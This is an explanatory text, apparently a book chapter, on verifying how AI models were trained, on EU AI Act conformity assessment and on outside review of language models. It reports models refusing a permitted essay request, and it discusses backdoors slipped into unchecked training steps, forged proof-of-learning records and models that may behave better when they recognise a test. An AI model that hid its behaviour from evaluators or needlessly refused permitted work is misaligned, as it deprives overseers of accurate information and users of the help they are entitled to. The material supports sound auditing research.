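Jia and colleagues therefore proposed checking short segments of the run. During training, the developer saves checkpoints of the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which examples each step used, and hashes of those examples. The developer encrypts, signs and timestamps this record. The verifier first runs a statistical test of whether the initial weights look random. ResNet-20's weights no longer passed this test after about seven training steps, so a developer can't easily present a partly trained model as a fresh start. The verifier then loads some of the checkpoints, repeats the training from each one to the next, and accepts the segment if the new weights are close enough to the recorded ones.

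The method requires no change to the training, but it trades storage against the verifier's computing time. Each pass through the data took 390 steps in these experiments. With a checkpoint every 13 steps, a verifier who checks five segments per pass repeats a sixth of the training. The developer has to store 6,000 checkpoints, which take up about 550 gigabytes for ResNet-50's 23 million weights.

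In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2022), Fang, Jia and colleagues, including several of the method's inventors, later produced false records that passed verification and took far less computation than honest training. The false records exploited the tolerance that verifiers must allow for rounding differences and the verifiers' predictable rule for choosing which segments to check. The researchers concluded that nobody can currently prove the method robust, because no theory describes the noise in training well enough. They recommended relying more on cryptography, for instance by making developers commit to their data in advance.

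Jia and colleagues designed the method mainly for ownership disputes, in which a thief has the finished weights but not the training record. An audit must guard against cheating by the developer, who has the complete record and has time to alter it before submitting it.

Choosing the segments to check only after the developer has committed to the record prevents the developer from predicting which ones will be checked. In *SciCheck* (2026), the developer commits to all the checkpoints of one pass through the data with a single hash and afterwards keeps only the segments drawn for checking. But sampling can still miss small frauds. If an auditor repeats a random 1 per cent of the steps, a developer who falsified 100 steps has about a 37 per cent chance of escaping detection, and one who falsified ten has about a 90 per cent chance. Ten falsified steps can be enough to plant a backdoor, since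 a few examples can suffice.

### Testing whether the model saw the declared data

Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, wanted a test cheap enough to apply to every segment. It relies on the fact that a language model is temporarily better at predicting text on which it has just trained. For an example d and a checkpoint W, they define memorisation as

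M(d, W) = average loss on held-out texts − loss on d

where the loss measures how badly the model predicts a text. If the average loss is 3.2 and the loss on d is 3.0, memorisation is 0.2. In an honest record, it peaks at the checkpoint immediately after the model trained on d and then fades. A developer who invents checkpoints, or joins two unrelated runs together, breaks this pattern.

To make it harder to substitute data afterwards, the developer has to calculate the random seed s from the data:

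s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the examples, ∘ joins the hashes end to end, and r is a number the developer chooses freely. The seed determines the initial weights and the order of the examples. Changing one bit of one example therefore changes the entire order, so it no longer matches the memorisation in the checkpoints. The developer also cannot design an example to push the weights in a chosen direction, because nobody knows in advance what the weights will be when training reaches that example.

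The researchers trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and also examined published checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have up to a billion parameters. Testing 1 per cent of the data added about 1.3 per cent to the computation needed for training. With GPT-2, the test could distinguish honestly reported segments from ones that had skipped as little as 5 per cent of the declared data.

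The test can't detect added data, because the auditor doesn't know which texts to check. When the researchers secretly added computer code amounting to 5 per cent of one training segment, the weights changed by an unusual amount during that segment, and rerunning it exposed the addition. Choi and colleagues say that a modest addition to a few segments would escape detection, so the method cannot yet find backdoors or copyright violations. It also doesn't work for reinforcement learning, where the data don't exist before training starts. The auditor also has to see the data, weights and code, which many companies would refuse to show.

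### Making two runs match exactly

If honestly repeating a training run gave identical weights, the auditor would not need to tolerate any differences, and a single wrong bit would count as evidence. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by calculating in 64-bit arithmetic and rounding to 32 bits after each layer. Rounding removes most differences between processors, but it fails when two results lie on either side of a rounding boundary. This happens in their three-number example, where the exact sum is almost halfway between 23.375 and 23.390625. For values near a boundary, the developer records whether the computer rounded up or down, and the auditor copies that choice.

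The developer and the auditor then combine the hashes of their checkpoints in pairs, and the resulting hashes in pairs again, until one remains. If their final hashes match, so do all the checkpoints. If not, they go back down this tree of hashes to find the first checkpoint where they disagree. With 1,024 checkpoints this takes ten rounds, after which a judge has to repeat only one short segment of training to see who is right.

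The method gave identical results on three types of Nvidia GPU, both for training ResNet-50 and for fine-tuning (further training) a GPT-2 model with 117 million parameters. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing took 1.3 to 1.7 times as long. Storing the rounding records was a larger burden than the extra time. They took up 96 megabytes per step after compression, which would come to about 7.5 terabytes for the full ResNet-50 run, although the auditor needed only about 25 of the recorded choices per step.

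A dishonest developer could still steer the result by choosing the rounding directions. With n choices, there are up to 2ⁿ possible models, but all come from the declared data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues think it unlikely that a developer could produce a model the client would reject. The bigger practical problem is that a trustworthy party must repeat the whole training and see everything involved.

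Newer systems avoid the rounding records. *Verde* (2025) introduced a software library that performs each sum in a fixed order on every type of processor. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes a language model with 1.61 billion parameters that the company Gensyn trained using this library. Anyone can repeat any training step on an ordinary Nvidia GPU, PC processor or Apple computer and compare the result bit for bit. The order of the data depends only on the seed and the dataset, not on the number of machines, so one computer can reproduce a step that a cluster performed.

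No single auditor could afford to repeat the entire run, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check individual steps. A backdoor could be in any step that nobody has repeated, so the volunteers need to cover every step. If they picked steps at random, covering a run of 100,000 steps would take about 1.2 million checks on average because many would be duplicates, so it would be much more efficient to assign the steps.

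Fixing the order of additions in every sum slows the hardware down. *CertiSum* (2026) instead uses 4-bit numbers and identifies the sums that the hardware can calculate without rounding, so the order doesn't matter. It handles the remaining sums with exact routines. Training gives identical results on AMD and Nvidia GPUs and is often faster than with the usual 16-bit numbers. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) leaves the developer's training unchanged. It determines how several generations of Nvidia GPUs round and order their sums, and can reproduce their matrix multiplications exactly on an ordinary processor.

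*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) combines exact repetition with a signed record. At every update, a program on the developer's computer stores fingerprints of the weights and the data and links them to the previous entry. It also repeats randomly chosen steps. An outsider can later ask whether a particular example was in the training data. Liu and Sharma tested the system on models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. In a reference run with a 2-billion-parameter model, it increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%.

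This method adds little overhead, but the practical version depends on the developer being unable to forge, copy or modify the program that signs the record. The program is deliberately hard to read, but it runs on a machine the developer controls, so an auditor who suspects a well-funded developer should hesitate to rely on that protection.

### Proofs that keep the data secret

All these methods require someone to see the data or to trust a program that does. A zero-knowledge proof shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer first commits to the data and weights, much as with a hash. Software translates the training program into a very large system of equations, and the developer produces a proof that the committed values satisfy the equations. The auditor can check the proof without repeating the training, and a false proof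 has a negligible chance of passing. According to *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), such a proof rules out forbidden examples, skipped or reordered updates and altered settings.

Producing the proof takes a very large amount of computation, because every training step adds more equations. *zkDL* (2023) reports less than a second per update for an eight-layer network with 10 million parameters. Another system, Kaizen, takes about 15 minutes per step for the image network VGG-11, according to *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026). Srivastava and colleagues give 22 minutes and say the network was a simplified version that also had 10 million parameters. At 15 minutes per step, a run of 78,000 steps would take more than two years to prove. Liang and colleagues consider it impractical to prove every step of a large language model's training with current techniques.

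One way to reduce the computation is to prove only the fine-tuning of a small add-on, called an adapter, while the large model underneath stays fixed. *VeriLoRA* (2025) does this for models with billions of parameters. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) calls adapters the natural starting point and notes that developers can combine the proofs for individual steps into one certificate for the whole run. However, a backdoor already in the underlying model would remain, and the proof would still be valid.

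Liang and colleagues have the developer prove how well the finished model does on test texts, instead of proving how it was trained. The developer commits to the weights before the auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't adapt the model to them. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Checking the proof took less than half a second. The proof certifies only the test result, not which data the developer used, so a model trained on forbidden data could pass.

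Secrecy can also protect a dishonest developer. If the committed dataset contains poisoned examples, a valid proof shows that the developer trained on them correctly, and the auditor never sees them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system called ZkAudit that partly solves this. After the developer has proved that the committed data produced the committed weights, auditors can request the result of a calculation on the data and weights, but they have to choose a calculation that would reveal the problem.

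### A faithful record of the wrong training

Donaghy and colleagues say that a single hash proves Open-1B was "trained exactly as declared". Even if every step is verified, the declared data may be unsuitable. If the overspeed warning was trained on wrong labels, an auditor could repeat the training bit for bit and match every hash, and the warning would still come at the wrong speed.

Training usually minimises an average error, and a perfect training record shows only that the algorithm did so, not that this was the right goal. Repeating SMIRK's training exactly would reproduce its tendency to reject the construction worker.

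## What an examiner may see under the EU AI Act

The methods for checking a training run all require the developer to keep records and show them to someone. The European Union's AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024, makes some of this a legal duty. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. The provider of a "high-risk" system, normally the company that develops it and sells it under its own name, must show that the system meets the Act's requirements before putting it on the market. This step is called conformity assessment.

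The requirements cover risk management, data, documentation, logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Most set an aim but no numerical threshold. Accuracy must be "appropriate", for example, and the provider chooses how to measure it. The Act does little for specifiability, because providers largely write their own specifications. It does much more for auditability, because it sets out what providers must record and what an outsider may demand to see.

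### Which systems are high-risk

A system is high-risk if it is, or is a safety component of, a product that needs third-party assessment under one of the EU laws listed in Annex I of the Act, such as those on medical devices, lifts or toys. A system can also be high-risk because it is used in one of the eight areas listed in Annex III: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. A system in one of these areas is exempt if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The provider makes that judgement but has to document it.

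*Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) criticises the product rule because it ignores the risk that AI itself adds. If a product law requires no outside assessment, an AI safety component in that product is not classed as high-risk, however unpredictable it is. The high-risk category therefore excludes most custom-made medical devices, including some whose errors could kill a patient.

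The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), adopted in July, amended the Act and narrowed the product rule further. A component used only for convenience or better performance no longer counts as a safety component, unless its failure would endanger health or safety. The amendments also moved machinery to a part of Annex I where each sector keeps its own procedures. Road vehicles and aviation were already in that part, so the Act's procedures don't apply directly to a car's pedestrian detector or a runway camera. Under Article 108, however, the Commission must take the Act's requirements into account in aviation rules.

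### Two routes to conformity

On the first route, providers carry out the assessment themselves, with no outside party involved. *Annex VI Conformity assessment procedure based on internal control* requires them to verify that their quality management system complies with the Act, examine their technical documentation to assess whether the AI system complies too, and verify that the development process and the plans for monitoring after sale match the documentation. The documentation must still be clear enough for a national authority to assess the system later, so the system should be auditable even if no independent body ever audits it.

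The second route, Annex VII, involves a notified body, an organisation that a national authority has appointed to assess products. Many notified bodies are private companies. The European Commission's *Article 43* page sets out who takes which route, and the 2026 amendments changed the rule for products.

| System | Route |
|---|---|
| Annex III, all areas except biometrics | Provider's own check |
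| Biometrics, harmonised standards fully applied | Provider chooses its own check or a notified body |
| Biometrics, standards missing or only partly applied | Notified body |
| Biometrics for police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions | As for other biometrics, but a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body |
| Products under Annex I, such as medical devices | The product law's own procedure, with most of Annex VII added |

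Most Annex III systems therefore go on sale without being checked by an outside examiner. A program that ranks job applicants or marks exams needs only its provider's approval. The Commission may extend Annex VII to these areas, but it must first consider how well self-assessment works and whether there are enough notified bodies.

Harmonised standards, mentioned in the table, are official technical standards for meeting a law's requirements. While no such standard exists, a notified body must examine every biometric system. Once standards cover the requirements, a provider that follows them can choose to skip this examination. Some product laws offer manufacturers a similar choice, and the amendments confirm that manufacturers keep it if they also apply standards covering all the AI requirements.

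### What the documentation must contain

The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine items as the minimum. The Act doesn't use DEEL's three terms, but each item mainly supports one or two of the properties they name.

| Item | Main contents | Property it mainly serves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. General description | Intended purpose, version, hardware, instructions for use | Specifiability |
| 2. Development | Design choices, what the system optimises, origin and labelling of data, test procedures, signed and dated test reports | Auditability, verifiability |
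| 3. Monitoring and control | Expected accuracy, including for particular groups of people; foreseeable unintended outcomes; human oversight | Specifiability, verifiability |
| 4. Performance metrics | Why they suit this system | Verifiability |
| 5. Risk management | How the provider identifies and handles risks | Specifiability |
| 6. Changes | Relevant changes over the system's life | Auditability |
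| 7. Standards | Harmonised standards applied, or the provider's own solutions | Verifiability |
| 8. Declaration | The provider's signed statement of conformity | Auditability |
| 9. Monitoring after sale | How the provider will track performance in use | Verifiability |

The second item is by far the most useful to an examiner. It includes test logs as well as reports, and complete logs would show how often the developers used their test set. The fourth item requires providers to justify their choice of performance measure. SMIRK's developers, for instance, would have had to explain why they counted badly drawn boxes around real pedestrians as false positives.

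Annex IV omits some things that are standard in aviation. It doesn't require a link from each requirement to the test that checks it. It also doesn't mention random seeds, checkpoints or hashes of the data, so an examiner may be unable to replay the training even with a complete file.

A provider has to build this file over time, because, as the guide *EU AI Act conformity assessment* points out, none of the required evidence can be produced during the assessment. If a team kept no notes on how it selected its images, nobody can reconstruct the selection three years later. Small and medium-sized companies, and some slightly larger ones, may use a simplified form, which notified bodies have to accept. A small company's biometric system can be as risky as a large one's, so examiners may have to ask for more evidence in such cases.

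### The examiner's powers in order

The European Commission's *Annex VII* page describes what a notified body may do once it has the application:

1. It examines the technical documentation.
2. Where relevant, it gets full access to the training, validation and test data, as far as its task requires. This can be remote access with security safeguards.
3. It may require the provider to supply more evidence or run more tests. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
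4. It may get access to the model, including its parameters, but only if this is necessary to assess conformity and all other reasonable means have proved insufficient. It has to give reasons for the request, and the laws on trade secrets and intellectual property still apply.

An examiner with early access to the data can look for near copies of training images in the test set, or for groups of people who hardly appear, without understanding the network. Such faults are common and serious, and the documentation may not reveal them.

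Putting the parameters last matters little if the examiner would only read them, since reading them reveals almost nothing. It matters more if the examiner wants to prove a property of the model, because the solvers that settled the ACAS Xu properties need every parameter as input. A provider could run such a solver and submit the result as further evidence, but the examiner would then have to trust the provider's tool or demand a proof that others can check.

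A reluctant provider can also argue that the examiner hasn't yet exhausted the other means, since more testing is nearly always possible and Annex VII doesn't specify how much is enough. A sensible reading would be that testing is insufficient when the question concerns behaviour on inputs that no test set could cover, such as a hidden reaction to one particular pattern.

### A face-recognition system from application to certificate

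Suppose a company wants to sell a system that compares the faces of people entering a stadium with photographs of 500 banned fans and alerts a steward when it finds a match. This example assumes that data-protection law allows such a system. The system performs remote biometric identification, which is on the Annex III list. No harmonised standard is available, so the company must go to a notified body.

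The company can choose any notified body with the right competence. The 2026 amendments introduced codes for these competences, and the company needs a body designated both for remote biometric identification and for systems that process images and video. (If the company had built the system on its own general-purpose model, the EU's AI Office would be responsible for the assessment and would entrust it to a notified body.) The company submits one application for assessment of its quality management system and another for assessment of the technical documentation, and declares that it hasn't lodged either with another notified body.

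The test report looks good. Among 20,000 people who were not on the list, the system raised two false alerts, or one in 10,000. At that rate, about four people in a crowd of 40,000 would be wrongly stopped at each match. The documentation must also give the accuracy for particular groups, and it reports no false alerts for Black women.

The examiner opens the test data and finds only 1,000 Black women in it. With no errors in 1,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent at 95 per cent confidence, which is 30 times the overall figure. To show a rate below one in 10,000, the company would need about 30,000 trials without an error. The examiner therefore requires a further test of that size, which produces 24 false alerts, or one in 1,250, eight times the overall rate.

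The examiner next checks the training data. Black women make up 10 per cent of the stadium's visitors but only 1 per cent of the training images. The Act requires data to be sufficiently representative for the intended purpose, and the examiner concludes that this data is not. The notified body must then refuse the certificate and give detailed reasons, including what is wrong with the data. The company must retrain the system before applying again.

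The company collects more images, retrains the model and reapplies. Because the retrained model is different, the company has to repeat the old tests as well. This time the system raises three false alerts among 30,000 new faces from the group. The notified body issues a certificate that identifies the provider and the system and states the conclusions and any conditions.

A year later the stadium wants to put 5,000 people on the list. Every extra photograph is another chance of a false match, so false alerts could rise roughly tenfold, to about 40 per game, even though no parameter has changed. The company must report the plan to the notified body, which decides whether to supplement the certificate or require a new assessment. The notified body also audits the company periodically. It may enter the premises where the company develops the system, and it can run more tests during those audits.

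The examiner in this example never needed the parameters. But the decisive judgement, that one in 1,250 was unacceptable, was not based on any figure in the Act, so another notified body might have accepted it.

### Harmonised standards and the dates now in force

Harmonised standards are meant to supply such figures, or at least agreed ways to obtain them. European standards organisations write the standards at the Commission's request, and a provider that follows one is legally presumed to meet the requirements it covers. A standard for face recognition could specify how to measure false alerts for each group and how many people to test. Until such standards exist, an examiner must judge accuracy with few agreed measurements.

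The standards are late, and the 2026 amendments give this delay as a reason for changing the law. The European Union's *Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the same text before signature, adds that the national authorities were also delayed, as were common specifications, the Commission's possible substitute for standards. *European Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a paper on medical devices, argues that the lack of standards may be surmountable, since assessors can refer to the state of the art, but expects it to cause compliance problems and costs for developers and notified bodies.

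Writing the standards is difficult for technical reasons as well. A European technical report on the subject discusses problems with data quality, metrics and turning definitions into something an assessor can apply, according to its catalogue entry, iTeh Standards' *Artificial Intelligence Conformity Assessment*. EASA's MLEAP project ran into the data quality problem when none of its tools could isolate the factors that make a dataset representative. A committee can't standardise a measurement that nobody knows how to make, though it can agree on a procedure for experts to follow.

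The delay led legislators to postpone the rules for high-risk systems by 16 months for Annex III and by a year for products.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for Annex III systems, including biometrics |
| 28 January 2028 | Deadline for notified bodies under the product laws to apply for designation under the AI Act |
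| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for existing high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

Other systems on the market before the relevant date remain exempt until their design changes significantly. According to the European Union's explanation of this rule, a company that has lawfully sold a single unit before that date can keep selling units of the same type without any assessment. The stadium system could therefore stay on sale for years if the first unit went into service in November 2027. An authority may have to decide whether retraining on new data changes a system's "design". Retraining ought to count if the new model behaves differently.

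### Audits in practice and the danger of checking only documents

No provider needs a certificate under the Act before December 2027, so experience so far comes mainly from voluntary schemes and preparatory work. In 2021 the testing company TÜV AUSTRIA and machine-learning researchers at Johannes Kepler University Linz published an audit catalogue covering software development, functional requirements, data quality, data protection and ethics. They limited it to supervised learning in low-risk applications and thought it would be some time before some high-risk applications could be certified. The Act requires outside assessment for some of the systems the catalogue left out.

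In 2022 Germany's information security agency BSI, the association of TÜV testing companies and the research institute Fraunhofer HHI proposed a "certification readiness matrix" to record how auditable AI systems are in different uses and at different stages of their life, and to track progress over time. They warned that many audit methods and tools were still research topics and not yet practical. Such a matrix is useful because a system may be auditable in some respects but not others. Its data may be well documented, for example, while nobody has a reliable way to test its robustness. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, has since issued a *Conformity assessment guideline*, which covers topics including substantial modifications, standards and notified bodies.

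Critics fear that audits will turn into document checks, in which a notified body could approve a well-written file about a poor system. The body has an incentive to do so because the provider chooses and pays it. Jacobs and colleagues report that scholars have criticised this dependence on private assessors who have contracts with the companies they assess. The wording of the Act gives the fear some support, because Annex VII starts from documents and a notified body has to run its own tests only if it isn't satisfied with the provider's.

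Jacobs and colleagues work for the German Accreditation Body, which checks the competence of assessors, but they write in their own name. They defend the attention to paperwork and procedures because they think a one-time inspection is inconclusive if a system keeps learning or nobody can follow how it works. In their view, an assessor also has to know how the company deals with unexpected behaviour and return later to check whether the company does what its documents promise. They add that the European accreditation bodies prefer notified bodies under Annex VII to meet the standard for certifying products, not just the one for auditing management systems.

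But they don't think examining the organisation is enough. For AI in products, the original Act gave assessors access to data and models but didn't always require them to examine the company's quality management. The Commission's proposal for the amendments would have reversed this, and Jacobs and colleagues warned that some assessors could then approve a system without examining it. The final text adds the quality-management assessment and the periodic audits, but keeps assessors' powers to see data, demand tests and, as a last resort, inspect the model.

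This reply is convincing for assessments that use those powers. In the stadium example, an examiner who read only the file would have seen a perfect result for Black women. The examiner found the fault by counting the faces that result was based on. The reply doesn't hold for the many Annex III systems that providers check themselves. Annex VI requires only a single check, with no later audits by an outsider, and a provider who missed a gap in the data while building a system may well miss it again while reviewing the documents.

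## Large language models under outside review

The developers of a runway camera can at least try to write down what its one function requires, but a large language model, the kind of network behind chatbots and coding agents, has no single function. Its developer trains it to predict text and then to follow instructions, and customers use the same model to draft letters, check contracts or run software projects. Nobody foresees many of these uses before the model is on sale.

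Neither the United States nor the European Union requires an authority or notified body to certify a large language model before release. The EU AI Act puts the most capable models in a separate category, "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", but their developers assess and reduce the risks themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. OpenAI (2026) issued a Frontier Governance Framework in May to explain how its practices fit both sets of rules. It also mentions ISO 42001, a standard for how an organisation manages its AI work, but a certificate under that standard would not show how a particular model behaves. A product built on a language model, such as a program that ranks job applicants, can be high-risk under the AI Act, but the assessment then covers the product.

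### Specifications in prose

Developers write down how their models should behave. OpenAI's Model Spec contains principles such as "assume best intentions", firmer limits under the heading "stay in bounds", and worked examples. Anthropic's constitution describes how its model Claude should act and why. Both are written in prose and leave much more to the reader's judgement than a numerical threshold such as 340 knots does.

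Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, looked for places where such documents contradict themselves or give too little guidance. They proceeded as follows:

1. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, such as "task adherence" and "business optimization".
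2. For each pair, one of three models wrote a request that forces a choice between the two values. The researchers also had two slanted versions written, each from a user who clearly favours one side. After they removed refusals and failed attempts, more than 410,000 requests remained.
3. Twelve models answered: five each from Anthropic and OpenAI, and one each from Google and xAI.
4. For each request, Claude 4 Opus described a range of possible answers, from 0 (strongly opposes the value) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers used this scale to score the actual answers.
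5. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and took the larger of the two as the measure of disagreement.

A user with a board meeting in 30 minutes asks a model for a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve the company's IT costs. The model can do exactly as the user asks, or it can protect the company from making a promise that nobody can guarantee.

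The researchers counted a standard deviation of 1.5 or more as high disagreement. A standard deviation can't exceed half the distance between the highest and lowest scores, so at least two models must be three or more points apart. Six models scoring 2 and six scoring 5 would give exactly 1.5. But eleven models scoring 6 and one scoring 0 would give 1.66, so a single outlying model can put a request on the list.

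Of about 300,000 sufficiently distinct requests, more than 220,000 produced significant disagreement between at least one pair of models, and more than 70,000 did so among most of the models. Disagreement between different companies' models is weak evidence of a gap in either company's specification, because the companies may want their models to behave differently. Disagreement among OpenAI's five models is more informative, since OpenAI trained them all to follow the same document. It still only suggests a possible gap, because the models differ in size and age, and underspecified training can make even identical networks behave differently.

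The researchers also tried fewer than 3 per cent of the roughly 5.5 million possible pairs from the list of values. Requests involving serious biological or chemical risks are under-represented because the models that wrote the requests often refused to write them.

### Two principles that conflict

One request was for an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The Model Spec required models to present perspectives from any point of an opinion spectrum, to treat no topic as off limits, and to be factually accurate. A persuasive essay would satisfy the principle on perspectives but break the one on accuracy, and a refusal would do the reverse. An essay that gave the critics' arguments alongside the evidence against them would be a sensible compromise, but the user didn't ask for that, and a strict judge could fault it under either principle.

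All five OpenAI models refused to write the vaccine essay. Zhang and colleagues consider this a violation, partly because the Model Spec included a similar case in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. The comparison is imperfect because a tobacco company's business plan need not contain any false statements, whereas the central claim of the vaccine essay is false. The Model Spec had no rule for requests to defend an opinion that rests on a factual error. OpenAI could add one, for instance requiring the model to write the essay but state that strong evidence contradicts its main claim. A tester could then check answers against that rule.

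The five models behaved alike, so this conflict would not have appeared on a list of their disagreements. The researchers found it by checking the answers against the specification.

Other conflicts are harder to settle with an extra rule. Some requests for technical information could come from a researcher or from someone planning harm. Answering may break a safety principle, but refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions". The model can't verify who is asking, so any rule will sometimes produce the wrong result. Whoever writes the specification has to decide which mistake is worse, much as SMIRK's developers had to weigh missed pedestrians against ghost braking.

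### Measuring whether models comply

Zhang and colleagues used three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to check whether answers complied with the Model Spec. They gave each model the whole spec, a request and an answer. The table counts an answer as flagged if at least two of the models rated it non-compliant or ambiguous. Each column covers 1,000 requests.

| Result for OpenAI's five models | Random requests | High disagreement among all twelve models | High disagreement among OpenAI's models |
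|---|---|---|---|
| No answer flagged | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some flagged, some not | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| All five flagged | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

The bottom row is the researchers' main evidence of faults in the specification. If a specification is consistent, at least one of five very different answers should usually comply, so five failures suggest that no answer could have complied. Among the cases that divided OpenAI's models, the share in which all five answers failed rose from 0.7 per cent where disagreement was lowest to 9.7 per cent where it was highest.

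In the middle row, where OpenAI's models disagreed, the specification usually did separate acceptable answers from unacceptable ones, as a requirement should. The fault in those cases lies more with the models than with the specification. In the top row, very different answers all passed. When one user asked how to build tools for self-defence, every model declined to explain how to make a firearm, but some suggested safe alternatives and others offered nothing. The specification gave the judges no reason to prefer the helpful answers.

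All these figures depend on judges who often disagreed. Over 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1 per cent, Gemini 36.5 per cent and o3 35.5 per cent. Two judges picked at random agreed on about 72 per cent of answers. That sounds respectable, but judges who flagged answers at random at these rates would agree about 52 per cent of the time. A statistic called Fleiss' kappa corrects for this:

κ = (0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42

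The judges achieved only 42 per cent of the possible improvement over chance. In one case, a parent wanted a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. o3 accepted the answer because everything in it was true, while Claude objected that leaving out two established theories was itself inaccurate. If one judge's objection is enough to flag an answer, the share of answers flagged rises from 9.7 to 49.4 per cent.

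*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) used a more lenient standard, which required a developer's models to at least satisfy the developer's own specification when its own models judged the answers. The researchers wrote prompts to test more than 100 statements from these specifications. Across 16 models from six developers, they still found compliance gaps of up to 20 per cent.

Developers have since replaced the models in both studies, so the percentages don't describe today's models. The problem with the judges remains, because a more capable judge still has to interpret the same vague sentence.

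### What a score on sampled prompts can support

Engineers could evaluate the ACAS Xu network at every grid point, but they can't evaluate a language model on every prompt. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or parts of words), there are about 10⁴⁷ possible prompts of only ten tokens, and real conversations run to thousands. A proof could cover every prompt without running each one, but current solvers can't handle networks as large as language models, and nobody has translated "assume best intentions" into a formula that a solver could check.

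Outside reviewers are left with testing a sample of prompts. As in the stadium example, 1,000 tests without an error are consistent with a failure rate of 0.3 per cent. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day could fail 300,000 times a day, even if its users wrote the same sort of prompts as the testers. Real users will write different prompts, and some will deliberately search for failures. A test over a bounded domain avoids this problem because it already includes every input a user could choose.

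Errors by the judge add a bias that a larger sample can't remove. Let p be the true share of non-compliant answers, a the share of good answers that the judge wrongly flags, and b the share of bad answers it misses. The measured rate is then

p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a

Suppose a model violates its specification in 1 per cent of its outputs, and an automated grader wrongly flags 5 per cent of the compliant outputs and misses 20 per cent of the violations. The measured violation rate is then 5.75 per cent, nearly six times the true rate. Testers can correct for this if people check a sample of the grader's verdicts and agree on what the specification means.

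These scores are still useful for comparing two versions of a model or finding a weak principle. But they can't support a claim that the model will never do something, which is roughly the kind of claim needed for the most serious risks from language models.

### METR's October review

METR, a non-profit organisation that tests advanced AI models, has reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) has a section on misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend. The section's argument is structured as a safety case and rests on eight claims, including that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe misalignment affecting all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe if it had gone unnoticed. These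 are judgements of likelihood rather than the failure rates per hour that an aircraft maker would give.

Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR in October. They called their review relatively lightweight. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included passages left out of the public one, and did not test the models or examine the company's records. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

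The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment was low as of July 2026. Their main reason was that the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and its success in training the models to behave well, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Because the conclusion depends mainly on the models' limited capability, Anthropic can't simply carry it over to a more capable model.

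The public version omitted examples that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a careful reader of that version would therefore have overestimated the monitoring, with no way of noticing the error.

Jurkovic and colleagues also weren't confident that their methods would have detected a higher risk, which greatly limits how much their agreement should raise a reader's confidence. Suppose, for illustration, that a reader is initially 90 per cent confident that a model's risk is low, and that a review gives a verdict of "low" for 95 per cent of low-risk models. If the review would also give that verdict for 60 per cent of high-risk models, a verdict of "low" raises the reader's confidence only to 93 per cent. If it would do so for just 5 per cent of them, confidence rises to over 99 per cent.

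### What reviewers learn by asking

METR had more information for earlier reviews. For the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts and other material. For the *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), completed in March, Anthropic shared an unredacted report on the model Claude Opus 4.6 and a draft of an internal critique, and answered more than two dozen questions.

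In the March review, METR graded each claim for the rigour of the analysis, the adequacy of the information and whether METR agreed. It accepted the overall conclusion that the risk was "very low but not negligible", though it found significant problems in the reasoning. It was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's tests. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in real use, and METR thought Anthropic hadn't examined this possibility deeply enough. It also objected that the main evidence for an upper limit on the model's autonomous abilities was a small survey of Anthropic's employees.

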